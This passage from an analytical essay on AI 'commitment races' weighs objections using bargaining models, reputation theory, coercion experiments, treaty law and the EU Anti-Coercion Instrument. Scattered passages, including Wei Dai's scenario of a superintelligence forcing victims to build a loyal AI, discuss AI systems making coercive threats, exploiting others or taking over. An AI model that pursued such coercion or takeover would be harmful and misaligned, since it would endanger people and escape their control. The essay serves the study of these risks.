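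But a normal predictor can foresee this too. It drives straight so that Alice will think of crazy predictors and give way, and she loses 1 where a closed-minded Alice would have lost nothing. Macé and colleagues show that in some situations no policy is both the best by the agent's revised beliefs and safe from this kind of manipulation. They consider an agent that revises its policy except where doing so would make it exploitable, but they prefer the version that can be exploited. They think the exception gives exploitation too much weight, because an agent that follows it still crashes into the predictors that really are crazy.

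Kokotajlo objected that this brings back the race, because agents that know others are open-minded will do outrageous things to change what the others think is possible, and will hurry to do them first. A defender of the proposal answered that Alice is no worse off than if she had known about crazy predictors all along. In that case she would have wanted to give way, and normal predictors would have taken advantage of that. Others therefore have a reason to show her only what she would have wanted to know anyway. Kokotajlo was not persuaded, because someone who gives in to ordinary threats could say much the same.

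Both are partly right. Open-mindedness removes one bad reason for haste, the fear that further thought will weaken an agent's position by changing its mind, but it doesn't remove the reward for frightening people in a new way. The size of that reward depends on how much one strange act can raise the probability others assign to the agent being crazy. If Alice works out from how such agents are likely to arise that only 5% of predictors are crazy, her expected loss is 0.5 from driving straight and 1 from swerving, so she keeps going and the trick fails. In the $10 case, a Bob who never gives in can tolerate up to 60% of unresponsive demanders. If each side loses 10 in a clash, he can tolerate only 20%, and a single shock might be enough to change his policy.

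Kokotajlo agreed that an agent's starting beliefs are probably harder to manipulate than its current ones, because an act the agent had already considered possible doesn't change them. However, Macé and colleagues note that an open-minded agent may sometimes want to become closed-minded, for instance because others can simulate a fixed policy more easily, which makes it a more effective commitment. An agent in a commitment race would have this incentive.

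### Knowledge, power and bargaining position

The reader who stressed the loss of flexibility also thought the real contest is over knowledge. An agent that predicts the consequences of its commitments better than others can choose good ones and gives up less by making them, so it will usually win. Kokotajlo agreed that knowledge matters but denied that knowing more always gives an agent more power. An ignorant agent may commit to "my plan or war", and a better-informed counterpart that yields to such commitments will go along with the plan because it knows about the commitment.

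Another reader argued that raw power, including intelligence, matters more than bargaining skill, because a threatener can't extract more from its victim than the harm it can do. If Bob expects $5 and Alice can cost him at most $1, even perfect negotiating can only get him down to $4, leaving her with $6. If Alice is very strong, she can hurt him much more, but then she probably doesn't need his cooperation. On this view, threats matter only between parties of similar strength, or where destroying things is much easier than making them. The reader thought both cases unlikely.

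The second case is more likely than that. Parfit's islander needs only one bomb to enslave his neighbour, and a weak state with a few nuclear weapons can threaten harm far out of proportion to what it produces. Kokotajlo accepted that one AI system might become so dominant on Earth that bargaining hardly matters, but power doesn't stop agents that can make commitments from making them too early. The reader himself made an exception for trade between different universes, where neither side can take what it wants, though he doubted that such trade is real.

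### Deals that cannot wait

Waiting can also rule out good agreements, because some are possible only while the parties don't know how things will turn out. For example, a homeowner can't insure a house against a lightning strike that has already happened. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, applies this idea to a period of explosive AI progress.

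Its main example is a deal between the United States and China. Each controls 10 units of resources and has a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner would get 10,000 units and the loser 1. Suppose both care about the order of magnitude of what they control, so that going from 10 to 100 units is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000. Then the gamble is worth as much as a guaranteed 100 units (the square root of 10,000 × 1), while an even split would give each 5,000. Even a side with a 92% chance of winning would prefer the even split, but once it had won, it would have no reason to share.

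Forethought takes the danger of deciding too early seriously, citing Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth. Most people, short of money and unfamiliar with shares, sold them almost at once for very little. Forethought's proposed safeguards include a cap on how much of their future resources people can sign away, perhaps 10%, and a clause that lets a later AI model void a deal if the reasoning behind it was poor given what the parties could have known. The clause resembles open-mindedness because it corrects mistakes in the original decision without rescuing everyone who lost the bet.

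For agreements between states, it suggests fixed terms, and cites the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years. But if both sides know that a deal will soon expire, they may race to be in the best position to renegotiate. A lasting deal also needs a way to stop the side that pulls ahead from breaking it. One of Forethought's suggestions is to use AI systems that enforce the terms even against the party that built them. Both sides would then be using the power of self-binding that worried Kokotajlo to keep a joint promise.

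A joint deal avoids blind clashes, since each side sees the terms before it signs. But the parties still have to agree on those terms, and the race can return at that stage, with a real deadline. Each side prefers anything above 100 units to the gamble, so a yielder would accept 200 units and leave 9,800 for the other. On the same scale of value, demanding 9,800 breaks even only if about 85% of counterparts yield, because the extra 4,800 units over an even split mean little to someone who could lose nearly everything. An AI system that values resources strictly in proportion to their amount, however, values the gamble at about 5,000 units, the same as an even split, so it loses nothing by demanding 9,800 and letting the talks fail.

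## Fourth objection: reputation restrains agents that will meet many others

Most bargainers will bargain again. If others find out what Alice and Bob did, both have to consider how today's choice will affect later offers. Kokotajlo accepts that in everyday life this effect usually matters more than the immediate stakes. Even a narrow consequentialist, he writes in *The Commitment Races problem*, won't give its lunch money to a school bully if it expects much more bullying to follow.

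When Alice demands $8, Bob loses $2 by refusing. If his refusal leads one later counterpart to ask for $5 instead of $8, he gains $3. Refusing therefore pays if it has more than a two-thirds chance of changing one later demand. If a clash instead costs each side $10, refusing leaves him $12 worse off than yielding, and he has to change four later demands to break even.

Reputation also makes refusal less of a public good. If Bob's refusals are on record under his own name, he gets the benefit himself.

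A record can restrain Alice too, because people may stop dealing with her. Suppose she expects 70% of counterparts to yield, so demanding $8 earns her 60 cents more on average than a fair split. If someone who would have split $10 with her hears about the demand and goes elsewhere, she loses $5. A 12% chance of this cancels her gain. Even if she is certain that Bob will yield, she loses money by making the demand if that chance is above 60%.

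Reputation restrains an agent only if others can choose to deal with someone else. A buyer can drop a supplier who is known for last-minute demands, but a country can't move away from its neighbour. When the others can't leave, a reputation for carrying out threats may simply make them obey.

### The chain store that never fights

In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten described a puzzle about reputations for toughness. A chain store has branches in 20 towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If a rival opens one, the store can share the market or start a price war that hurts both. Fighting the first few rivals seems the obvious way to scare off the rest.

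In the last town, however, the store has no later rivals to deter. It will share the market, and the rival knows this and opens its shop. Since a price war in the nineteenth town can't change what happens in the twentieth, the store has no reason to fight there either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so every rival opens and the store never fights. If Bob faced 20 demanders in this way, he would yield to all of them and collect $40, whereas splitting fairly with all of them would have brought him $100.

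Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, found that this result changes if the rivals think there is a small chance that the store likes price wars. An ordinary store then has a reason to fight, because sharing a market even once would reveal that it is ordinary. The rivals expect this and stay out until near the end.

The payoffs in the $10 case fit their model. Suppose Bob is a yielder, but everyone can see how his earlier bargains went and thinks he might be a true refuser. The last person he meets will ask for $5 only if the chance that he is a refuser seems higher than 37.5%. For the second-to-last person, 14% is enough (37.5% squared), and for the one before that about 5%, because a yielder with more bargains ahead of him has more reason to pretend to be a refuser.

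| Chance others give to Bob being a true refuser | Who may still demand $8 |
|---|---|
| 10% | The last 2 people he meets |
| 1% | The last 4 |
| 0.1% | The last 7 |
| 0.01% | The last 9 |

If the chance that Bob is a true refuser is 10%, the second-to-last person demands $8. If he isn't one, he refuses about 19% of the time, so this person expects a refusal 27% of the time overall, and the demand is still worth making. If Bob does refuse, the last person raises their estimate of the chance that he is a true refuser to 37.5% and demands $8 only one time in three, which is just enough to make refusing worth $2 to Bob.

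Kreps and Wilson report a point by Paul Milgrom that reputation can still matter when each of the others knows Bob is a yielder but isn't certain that the rest know it.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached similar conclusions from a model in which rivals suspect that the store may be following a simple rule. A reputation is worth more when the store expects more challenges and cares more about the future, and it can deter rivals without much fighting. As the rivals' suspicion shrinks towards nothing, so does the chance of a price war, but the threat of one still has some deterrent effect. In one of their real examples, Procter & Gamble faced fierce price wars with Maxwell House when it brought its Folger's coffee to the eastern United States. Milgrom and Roberts think this may have been central to its decision to stay out of New York City.

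By Kreps and Wilson's formula, Bob gives in at once if he is so impatient that each bargain is worth less than 40% as much to him as the one before. If a clash costs each side $10, the threshold is 80%. These percentages can also represent the chance that there will be another bargain, so when clashes are costly, Bob holds out only if he is fairly confident that more bargains will follow.

The doubt also needs a source. Suppose people are unsure only whether Bob had an opportunity to bind himself to refusing, and that they would observe such a step imperfectly. By Bagwell's argument, he would have gained nothing by binding himself, so they have no reason to suspect that he did, and Selten's puzzle returns.

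### A name for carrying out threats

The chain store is an aggressor, since it starts price wars to keep competitors out. The kind of reputation that protects Bob from demands can equally help Alice make them.

Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, studied a long-lived player who meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once and sees everything that happened before. They proved that if the opponents give any positive probability to the long-lived player always using the strategy it would most like to commit to, then that player, if patient enough, gets nearly as much as if it had committed.

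For example, suppose Alice meets 100 people in turn, and she and each of them write down claims without seeing the other's, as in the blindfold case. The others can claim $5 or $2, and they think there is a 1% chance that she has bound herself to claim $8 every time. As before, a person will claim $5 only if he thinks it at most 60% likely that she will claim $8. If she then does claim $8, the chance that she is bound goes up by at least two thirds of its previous value. Starting from 1%, this can happen at most nine times before the chance passes 60% and everybody claims $2. So if Alice always claims $8, even without binding herself, at least 91 people give way and she collects at least $728, compared with $500 from fair splits.

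The result is harder to apply to a target like Bob. Levine and Fudenberg note that when one side moves after the other, different strategies can look the same to an observer. If nobody has ever demanded $8 from Bob, his record doesn't show whether he would have refused, and he may have to face some demands before he can prove that he would. Alice doesn't have this problem, because every demand she makes goes on her record.

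Pei (2022), in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, showed that in one class of games a patient player can benefit from a reputation even if each newcomer sees only what the player did in the previous round. But this benefit can disappear if newcomers suspect even slightly that something other than a commitment explains what they see.

Reputation therefore favours the party that will be around longest and has a record others can see. That party may be the potential bully, such as a company dealing with thousands of one-time customers, or the target, such as a government that many separate kidnappers might approach.

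If both sides will be around for a long time, theory gives much less guidance. *Reputation*, a set of lecture slides by Manea (2016), contrasts Levine and Fudenberg's result with the case where everybody knows exactly what game they are playing. In that case, a patient player can end up with almost any payoff above a certain minimum. Kokotajlo cites results of this kind, called folk theorems, as a reason why the first to commit can win even when the same parties meet repeatedly. Suppose Alice and Bob both assume that she will respond to a single refusal by fighting in every later round. Bob can have $2 a round or nothing, so he gives in each time. If both instead assumed that Bob would punish her in the same way, she would never ask for more than $5.

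### Two bargainers who both pretend to be stubborn

Kreps and Wilson also study the case where a single rival challenges the store repeatedly and each is unsure how tough the other is. They compare the result to a game of Chicken in which each side keeps daring the other to go another round. Unless both are tough, one eventually gives in, but both usually lose money in the process.

Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, built a theory of bargaining on this idea. Each side announces a demand and then waits for the other to accept it. A few people are truly obstinate and will never take less than they asked for, and everyone else can pretend to be one of them. Delay costs both sides, and ordinary bargainers give in at a rate that leaves the other side indifferent between waiting and giving in itself. If Alice demands A and Bob demands B, and r is the rate at which money loses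 value to Bob while he waits, then

Alice's rate of giving in = r × (10 − A) / (A + B − 10)

Suppose both demand $8 of the $10, money loses 1% of its value a day, and each thinks there is a 1% chance that the other is obstinate. Then each has a third of a percent chance of giving in on any given day. They take about five months on average to reach a deal, and the delay costs them about $6 between them. Each can expect $2, the same as if they had given in on the first day.

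Bob does much better if he insists on $5. Alice is offering him only $2, so he loses little by waiting another day. He is offering her $5, so she loses more than twice as much by waiting. The next table shows what happens if others think there is a 1% chance that Bob will never accept less than $5.

| Chance others give to Alice being immovable about her $8 | What happens at the start |
|---|---|
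| 1% | Alice gives in at once 94% of the time |
| 10% | Alice gives in at once 37% of the time |
| 16% | Neither gives in at once |
| 20% | Bob gives in at once 44% of the time |
| 50% | Bob gives in at once 94% of the time |

This is one of the better arguments for expecting fair outcomes, because it relies on greedy demands being harder to defend and doesn't require anyone to care about fairness. But it depends on obstinate people being rare, and a commitment race makes them common. If a fifth of those who demand $8 have truly bound themselves, Bob faces most of the pressure to concede. When he and the person making the demand have both truly bound themselves, they never reach a deal.

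Abreu and Gul found that delay disappears as the chance of meeting an obstinate type goes to zero. If there are also enough different obstinate types to imitate, the shares depend only on patience. Equally patient parties get $5 each, and if delay costs Bob twice as much as it costs Alice, he gets $3.33.

In 2015, Matthew Embrey, Guillaume Fréchette and Steven Lehrer published a laboratory test of the theory. When they introduced obstinate bargainers, their subjects copied the obstinate demands, as the theory predicts. But the subjects made aggressive demands too often and held out longer than they should have. So people do learn to pretend to be obstinate, though the waste may be larger than the calculations above suggest.

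### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Alice can exploit a long relationship without announcing any threat. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson described what they called extortionate strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the usual version, each player gets 3 points in a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0.

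In one extortionate strategy, Alice cooperates 11 times in 13 after a round in which both cooperated, half the time after she cooperated and Bob defected, 7 times in 26 after she defected and he cooperated, and never after both defected. Whatever Bob does, her long-run average score exceeds the 1 point from mutual defection by three times as much as his does. Bob does best by always cooperating, which gives him 1.91 points a round and her 3.73. If he doesn't notice what she is doing and just keeps improving his own score, he will end up always cooperating.

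Press and Dyson pointed out that if Bob does understand her strategy, the game turns into an ultimatum game. He can cooperate less until she changes her strategy. Each tenth of a point he gives up lowers her score by three tenths, so he can put quite a lot of pressure on her. Two players who both use her strategy end up defecting forever and get 1 point each, which resembles what happens when two early committers meet.

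In an experiment published in 2014, Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski had people play against computer programs, some extortionate and some generous. The extortionate programs outscored every human they played. But people refused to cooperate fully with them, which lowered the programs' scores more than their own, and the generous programs earned more than the extortionate ones. An extortioner that cares about its own total rather than about beating each opponent should therefore have been generous.

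This supports the reputation objection, with some limits. Bob has many rounds to teach Alice that he won't give in, he loses little by each refusal, and no single round can ruin him. The extortionate programs also couldn't announce that they would never change, which might have affected how long people resisted.

A 2000 evolutionary model by Martin Nowak, Karen Page and Karl Sigmund deals with strangers instead. Players divide a sum in the ultimatum game, and successful strategies spread. If proposers know nothing about responders, low offers and a willingness to accept them take over. Fair offers evolve if proposers can sometimes find out which offers a responder has accepted before. In the $10 game, at least 40% of proposers must again know about a strict refuser for reputation alone to support fairness.

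### Whether states' reputations follow them

Political scientists disagree about how much of this applies to governments. Barbara Walter studied separatist movements, where one government may face many similar demands, and her results largely match the chain-store models. She found that governments make fewer concessions when the country contains more groups that might ask for independence later, and that ethnic groups are more likely to seek self-determination after the government has given in to another group.

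Restraint through reputation can still lead to war. A government that refuses one region to discourage five others may have to fight over land it doesn't much value. Some of the separatists Walter discusses made their demands anyway.

In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press studied how leaders judged threats during crises in the 1930s and the Cold War. He concluded that they mostly considered the other side's current power and interests rather than its past behaviour. Between 1958 and 1961, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly threatened the Western position in Berlin and didn't follow through, yet Western officials didn't take his later threats less seriously. If Press is right, Bob gains little in later crises by refusing now, but Alice also gains little by building a reputation for carrying out threats.

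Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo replied in 2015 with a statistical study of many disputes. They found that countries that had backed down before were more likely to face new challenges. They explained that historians might miss this effect because challengers consider a target's reputation before a crisis begins, so when reputation prevents a challenge, there is no crisis to study.

These two findings are easier to reconcile than the dispute suggests. Press asks how leaders judge a threat once somebody has made it, whereas Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo ask who gets threatened in the first place. The reputation objection mainly needs the second effect. Even so, a state that backs down may also be weak in ways that the statistics don't capture, and challengers may be responding to that. (Todd Sechser has argued that fear of further demands helps explain why strong states' threats often fail.)

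### Where the brake fails

Kokotajlo's lunch-money case allows an exception when the stakes are high enough, or the effects on reputation small enough, that giving in is the better choice. Suppose today's bargain is over $10,000 and all of Bob's later ones are over $10. Refusing a demand for $8,000 costs him $2,000, and to recover it he would have to turn 667 later demands for $8 into fair splits. If the most important bargain between two AI systems decides most of what they will ever have, nothing that comes afterwards is large enough to restrain either of them.

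Threats that leave no later rounds are an even bigger problem for this objection. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) points out that Levine and Fudenberg's result depends on the lasting player expecting, with high probability, to play a very large number of rounds. Bob can't expect that if Alice may destroy him for refusing. Suppose that refusing her would deter everyone else he will ever meet, but might get him killed. With one bargain still to come, refusing is worthwhile only if the chance of being killed is below 20%. With a very long future, that limit rises to at most 60%, because if he is killed he also loses the future in which his reputation would have helped him. Parfit's islander with the bomb can therefore make his neighbour work for him no matter how many years they have left.

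Reputation also depends on agents being identifiable. If Alice can make each demand under a new identity, nobody can avoid her because of the last one. Bob can still protect himself if his own refusals are public. He is worse off if Alice is known and he is anonymous, because she can build a reputation for never backing down, while he loses $2 with each refusal and later demanders learn nothing about him from it.

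Some of these conditions seem more likely among AI systems than among people. To the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare in human society, Kokotajlo replies that AI systems may be able to make more devastating threats, and that some may be harder to retaliate against. An AI system may also not believe that powerful agents around it will bully it if it shows weakness, in which case it has no reason to look tough. And people do make brutal threats and fight ruinous wars, especially where there is no authority over them, so he wouldn't be reassured if AI systems did only as well as people have.

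A single AI system may run as many thousands of copies. If they all follow the same policy, and others know it, one copy's refusal protects all the others, so refusing once for $2 could change far more than one later demand. An exploiter gets the same advantage, since every copy benefits from the reputation that one copy earns. But developers often replace their systems, and a new version may bargain differently from the old one. Counterparts who know this will treat the old version's record as weak evidence, and the new version may have to earn its reputation again by refusing demands backed by threats that someone will actually carry out.

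## Fifth objection: outsiders punish coercive commitments

Most of the objections so far require Bob to protect himself by refusing, looking away or earning a reputation for toughness. A community may be able to protect him even if he gives in every time. Kokotajlo's example is kidnapping. Most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is a minor problem in most countries because governments suppress it. A ban on paying ransoms works differently, by making the victim's family refuse. Kokotajlo thinks that if AI systems took over and were only as good at this as people are, they would most likely squabble, perhaps fight occasionally, and then settle on norms and a stable government. He still considers the risk of something worse unacceptably high.

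Suppose Bob always yields, so Alice gets $8 whenever she demands it. If outsiders fine her $3, she keeps $5, the same as from a fair split. A smaller fine also helps, because Bob must then yield more often for her demand to break even. The break-even rate becomes 5/(8 − fine).

| Fine on a successful demand for $8 | What Alice keeps | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 62.5% |
| $1 | 7 | 71% |
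| $2 | 6 | 83% |
| $3 | 5 | 100% |

If 70% of counterparts yield, a fine of 86 cents is enough to deter coercion. Outsiders therefore don't need to provide all the deterrence as long as some victims refuse.

A flat fine of $3 would lead Alice to demand $9 and keep $6, so the fine has to grow with the demand. It also has to be larger if she might escape it. If outsiders catch only half of all demands for $8, they need to fine her $6 each time they catch her. The outsiders could give the money to Bob, who would then have less reason to refuse and risk a clash, but he would also gain by accusing people who had demanded nothing.

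### Paying to punish strangers

People usually have to give something up to punish someone. Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher tested whether people punish anyway, in experiments with Zurich students published in 2004. One student had 100 points and could give up to 50 of them to a second student, who had none. A third student had 50 points and could spend them on fines, with each point spent taking 3 points from the first student. Everyone was anonymous and played once, so the third student could not gain points or a reputation by punishing.

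In an experiment with 66 students in groups of three, about 60% of the outsiders punished a gift at any given level below half. Those who gave nothing lost an average of 42 of their 100 points, which left them with 58, slightly more than the 50 from sharing equally. Each 10 points kept beyond half brought a fine of about 8.4. At that rate, someone who kept $8 in the $10 case would be fined about $2.50, which is 50 cents less than the $3 gained over an equal split.

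Victims punished much harder than outsiders. In another of the experiments, two students could each keep 10 points or give them to the other, in which case they tripled. A student who kept the points gained 10. Partners, whether victims or not, took about 25 points from such a student on average, while an outsider took about 9 if the partner had cooperated. Cheating therefore lost points when the partner could punish it and was still slightly profitable when only an outsider could.

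Carpenter and Matthews, in *Norm Enforcement*, also report that outsiders punish less than victims do, but they point out that Fehr and Fischbacher's design had only one outsider. Two who each took $2.50 from Alice would be more than enough. (Nobody in these experiments made a threat, either, and people might punish extortion more severely than stinginess.)

Adding outsiders makes punishment more reliable if they act out of anger, but less reliable if each weighs the cost and would rather someone else paid it. Suppose any one of them can stop Alice by spending $1, and each would gain $3 if somebody did, because she would then ask each of them for $5 instead of $8. If they are all equally likely to act, and each is indifferent between acting and waiting, the chance that nobody acts is 11% with two outsiders, 30% with ten and 33% with a hundred.

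People also vary in how angry they get. Henrich and Henrich, in *Fairness Without Punishment*, ran similar experiments in two villages on Yasawa Island in Fiji and with students at Emory University in the United States. The villagers were much less willing than the students to punish, whether as victims or as outsiders, and most of them accepted offers of nothing. Whether AI systems would give up resources to punish strangers depends on how their developers train them, so neither group's results settle it.

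### Shunning and shared records

Outsiders can punish a bully more easily by refusing to deal with it, provided they know who the bullies are. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models this for medieval merchants, who often traded with people they would never meet again. The merchants in the model are tempted to cheat rather than threaten, but the incentives are similar, since a cheat also takes more than a fair share from a partner who can't prevent it.

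In the model, an honest trade earns each merchant 1, and a merchant who cheats an honest partner earns more. If everyone knows what everyone else did, the next merchant to meet a cheat can cheat him in return. That merchant has reason to, because cheating is profitable in itself and a merchant who lets a cheat off becomes the next target. If merchants know nothing about their partners' past behaviour, they all cheat every time.

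A judge who keeps records can solve this without informing everybody about everything. Before trading, each merchant pays the judge a fee to learn whether the other has an unpaid fine. A merchant who has paid the fee and is then cheated can complain, at some cost, and the judge orders the cheat to pay compensation. Nobody can force the cheat to pay, but the judge records the unpaid fine and other merchants then refuse honest trade. The scheme works if

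gain from cheating ≤ what the cheat has to pay ≤ (1 − fee) × w / (1 − w)

where w is how much the next trade matters compared with this one. The right-hand side is the value of staying in the market. A larger fine would drive the cheat away instead of making him pay. The compensation must also cover the cost of complaining, or victims won't bother. The rule that only merchants who have paid the fee can complain gives each of them a selfish reason to check the records.

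In one of the paper's examples, an honest trade earns 1, cheating earns 7, checking the records costs a third of the honest profit, and each trade is valued at 90% of the one before it. Staying in the market is then worth 6, just enough to make the cheat hand over his gain of 6.

In the $10 case, suppose looking at the records costs 50 cents, so a fair deal is worth $4.50. Alice will pay a $3 fine to stay in good standing if each bargain has at least a 40% chance of being followed by another. As with other kinds of reputation, this incentive fails in her last bargain or in a very large one.

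Milgrom and colleagues consider a judge who demands a bribe and, like Alice, commits early to reporting a false unpaid fine if the merchant refuses. In their solution, merchants refuse and lose that day's trade, because they expect that anyone who pays once will have to pay every time. The judge then loses the fee and gains nothing by asking. This requires somewhat more patience than before. In the example above, the next trade would have to matter about 91% as much as this one. The model does not solve the harder problem of a judge who takes bribes to hide real unpaid fines.

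The model also doesn't explain what stops a cheat from moving to another town where nobody has the records. At the Champagne fairs, the French trade fairs that inspired the model, officials controlled who could enter and locked up merchants they caught cheating, which goes beyond shunning. Historians also disagree about who enforced contracts there. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, found that public authorities did, rather than private judges. If they are right, the mathematics still holds, but the fairs are poor evidence that shunning works without a government behind it.

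### Refusing to honour what was extracted

Outsiders can also refuse to treat Bob's surrender as binding, without punishing Alice. Contract law does this through the doctrine of duress, under which a person can usually cancel an agreement they made because of an improper threat if they had no reasonable alternative.

In a 1989 English case, a haulier had agreed to deliver a small firm's basketware to Woolworths shops. When the job proved less profitable than expected, the haulier refused to continue unless the firm paid more. The firm depended on the Woolworths order and couldn't find another haulier in time, so it signed the new terms. The court later refused to make the firm pay the extra amount.

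Bob can give in at once and avoid a clash, knowing that a court will help him. How much this discourages Alice depends on what the court does. If it only restores the equal split, she risks nothing by trying, and her demand still pays on average unless Bob wins every time. If it takes the whole $8 from her, a 37.5% chance of losing in court removes her average gain.

Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, applies a similar idea to states. A treaty is void if one side obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the United Nations Charter. Some developing countries wanted the article to cover economic and political pressure as well. The conference instead condemned such pressure in a separate declaration, so Article 52 does not void treaties signed under economic pressure. In 1973, in a fishing dispute between Britain and Iceland, the International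 Court of Justice accepted the principle that a treaty obtained by the threat or use of force is void, but found no evidence that force had produced their agreement.

This mechanism works best when Alice demands a promise, or property whose value depends on others recognising her as the owner. It works badly when she demands cash she can hide or land her army occupies. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, 100 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution calling on others not to recognise the change, but Russia kept Crimea.

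Refusing to enforce promises made under threat can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. A captive can't buy freedom with a worthless promise to pay, and an army that can't rely on a peace treaty has less reason to stop fighting.

### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

The European Union has tried to organise retaliation in advance. In 2021 China blocked imports from Lithuania after Lithuania allowed an office using the name "Taiwanese" to open in its capital. The EU responded with the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law in force since the end of 2023. It lets the EU answer economic pressure on any member with measures such as tariffs or limits on investment and public contracts.

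The member states first vote on whether coercion has happened, and later on how to respond. The first vote needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 states, representing 65% of the EU's population. By November 2026 the EU had never used the instrument, according to denar.mk's *Европската Унија разгледува нов трговски инструмент против Кина*, a Macedonian news report that draws on Politico. In January 2026 the European Parliament asked the EU to use it after President Trump threatened to annex Greenland, a Danish territory. The EU negotiated instead, and Trump later softened his threats.

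*Putting a Price on Economic Coercion* (2026), from the Global Trade Policy Observatory (GTPO), suggests why the instrument stalls. It lists 27 publicly documented episodes of economic coercion against EU members since 2016. Even the broadest episode directly hit or exposed only seven states, and twelve members appear in none. Most of the states that must vote for a finding of coercion therefore have little at stake, but could suffer from the retaliation that may follow. The finding itself harms nobody, so GTPO proposes that the European Commission, the EU's executive, make the finding and the states keep control of the response.

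France and Germany proposed a new instrument in October 2026 that would reverse the burden of the vote, so that the Commission could act unless a qualified majority of states blocked it. Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026), in *Europe needs new trade tools*, argue that the EU already has the tool it needs against coercion and that what it lacks is the political will to use it. (Schaupp also wrote the GTPO paper, so the two are not independent.)

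The EU has never used the instrument, but that doesn't prove it has failed, since an effective deterrent would also go unused. Still, a state deciding whether to pressure Lithuania has to estimate the chance that fifteen governments will agree to respond. If a $3 fine is imposed only one time in five, Alice keeps $7.40 on average from counterparts who yield.

Alice may also be able to hit back. If stopping her costs an outsider $1 and is worth $3 to that outsider, retaliation that costs the outsider more than $2 makes stopping her a bad idea. Euronews' *China threatens retaliation as EU mulls trade “kill-switch”* (2026) reported that Beijing threatened retaliation over plans for a new instrument before the EU had adopted anything. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto measures against themselves.

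Kokotajlo accepts that the most capable AI systems might exploit everyone else, but compares this to government by an elite, which collects taxes and is usually not that bad. Wei Dai is less optimistic because human rulers need their subjects alive to work and have to worry about rebellion, whereas a superintelligence could demand that its victims build an AI loyal to it and then let that AI take over.

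### Norms among agents that never meet

In some commitment races no outsider could impose a fine, because the parties only reason about each other. Andrew Critch argues in *acausal normalcy* (2023) that shared norms could govern such agents too. He suggests working out what a great many distant civilisations would approve of or tolerate, instead of imagining what a single one might threaten. Each civilisation then has something like a vote on the norms and can refuse to trade with those who break them.

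Critch thinks that agents can do this by reasoning about each other, without simulating each other in detail. He cites a result in logic called Payor's Lemma. For example, suppose Alice and Bob each adopt the rule "I will ask for $5 if I can prove the following: if there is a proof that we both ask for $5, then we both do." A proof that both ask for $5 would also prove the statement inside the rule, which would make both of them ask for $5. So if there is a proof that both ask for $5, then both do. This is the statement each needed to prove, so both ask for $5. Neither has to follow an endless chain of guesses about the other's guesses.

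However, the same logic works if their rules specify $8 for Alice and $2 for Bob. The lemma shows how agents with matching rules can rely on each other, but not which rules they will have. Critch expects many norms to concern boundaries, such as skin, fences, computer firewalls and national borders, which nobody should cross without the consent of whoever is on the other side. These boundaries are easy to notice, so many agents who think about norms will think of them. Such a norm would count against extortion, but it would not determine how to divide $10.

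Wei Dai asked why distant civilisations would arrive at norms at all instead of merging their goals. Critch replied that merging also requires rules, because a participant could exaggerate its preferences to gain a larger share. Dai's other worry is harder to answer. If many civilisations lose control of their AI systems, most of the agents casting these votes may be AI systems their makers never intended. Another commenter expected the most aggressively expanding agents to control most of the resources, and an agent that already has what it wants loses little when others refuse to trade with it.

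Critch strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey such norms, and he says his argument does not solve AI safety. The argument is better read as a reason to expect less extortion among agents that think carefully about each other than as a prediction about the systems people are building.

### When punishers disagree

All of these mechanisms depend on outsiders agreeing on what counts as coercion. Courts sometimes struggle with this even when everyone accepts their authority. Pakistan's national airline threatened to stop supplying tickets to a British travel agent unless the agent gave up its claims to unpaid commission. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that this was not duress, partly because the airline honestly believed it owed nothing.

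In the earlier case where Bob has no use for more than $5, the Nash solution gives each of them $5 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives Alice $6.67. If Alice insists on $6.67, outsiders who favour the Nash solution will fine her for demanding $1.67 too much. If Bob insists on $5, outsiders who favour the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution will fine him for the same excess. With both kinds of outsider around, Alice and Bob each have allies who encourage them to hold out. Alice and Bob lose the $10, and the two groups of outsiders may then start punishing each other.

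A punishment norm is therefore a commitment too, and groups can race to establish one. A group that announces early what it will punish, and binds itself to carry out the punishment, leaves others to adapt to its definition of bullying. Kokotajlo says that agents benefit from going first with commitments meant to protect them from exploitation, just as they do with exploitative ones.

This objection is also hard to combine with the first, which recommends ignoring threats. An outsider who spends $1 to take $3 from Alice makes both of them worse off, so announcing the fine in advance is a threat in Parfit's sense, and it won't deter Alice if she ignores threats. She could make an exception for fines that only undo an unfair gain, but that works only if she and the outsiders agree about what is fair. Shunning avoids this problem when the person doing it would rather trade with someone else,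 because announcing it is then only a warning, which even someone who ignores all threats has reason to take seriously.

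## How often threats between states succeed

In the basic $10 case, Alice gains by binding herself to demand $8 only if more than 62.5% of her counterparts yield. Political scientists have measured how often demands backed by threats succeed between states, and their estimates range from about 4% to about 75%, depending on what they counted and what they called success.

Most counts of how often threats succeed cover what Schelling called compellent threats, which are meant to make the target change what it is doing or hand something over. Deterrent threats are meant to keep the target from acting. If Bob has $5 and Alice threatens him to get $3 of it, her threat is compellent.

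### The main counts

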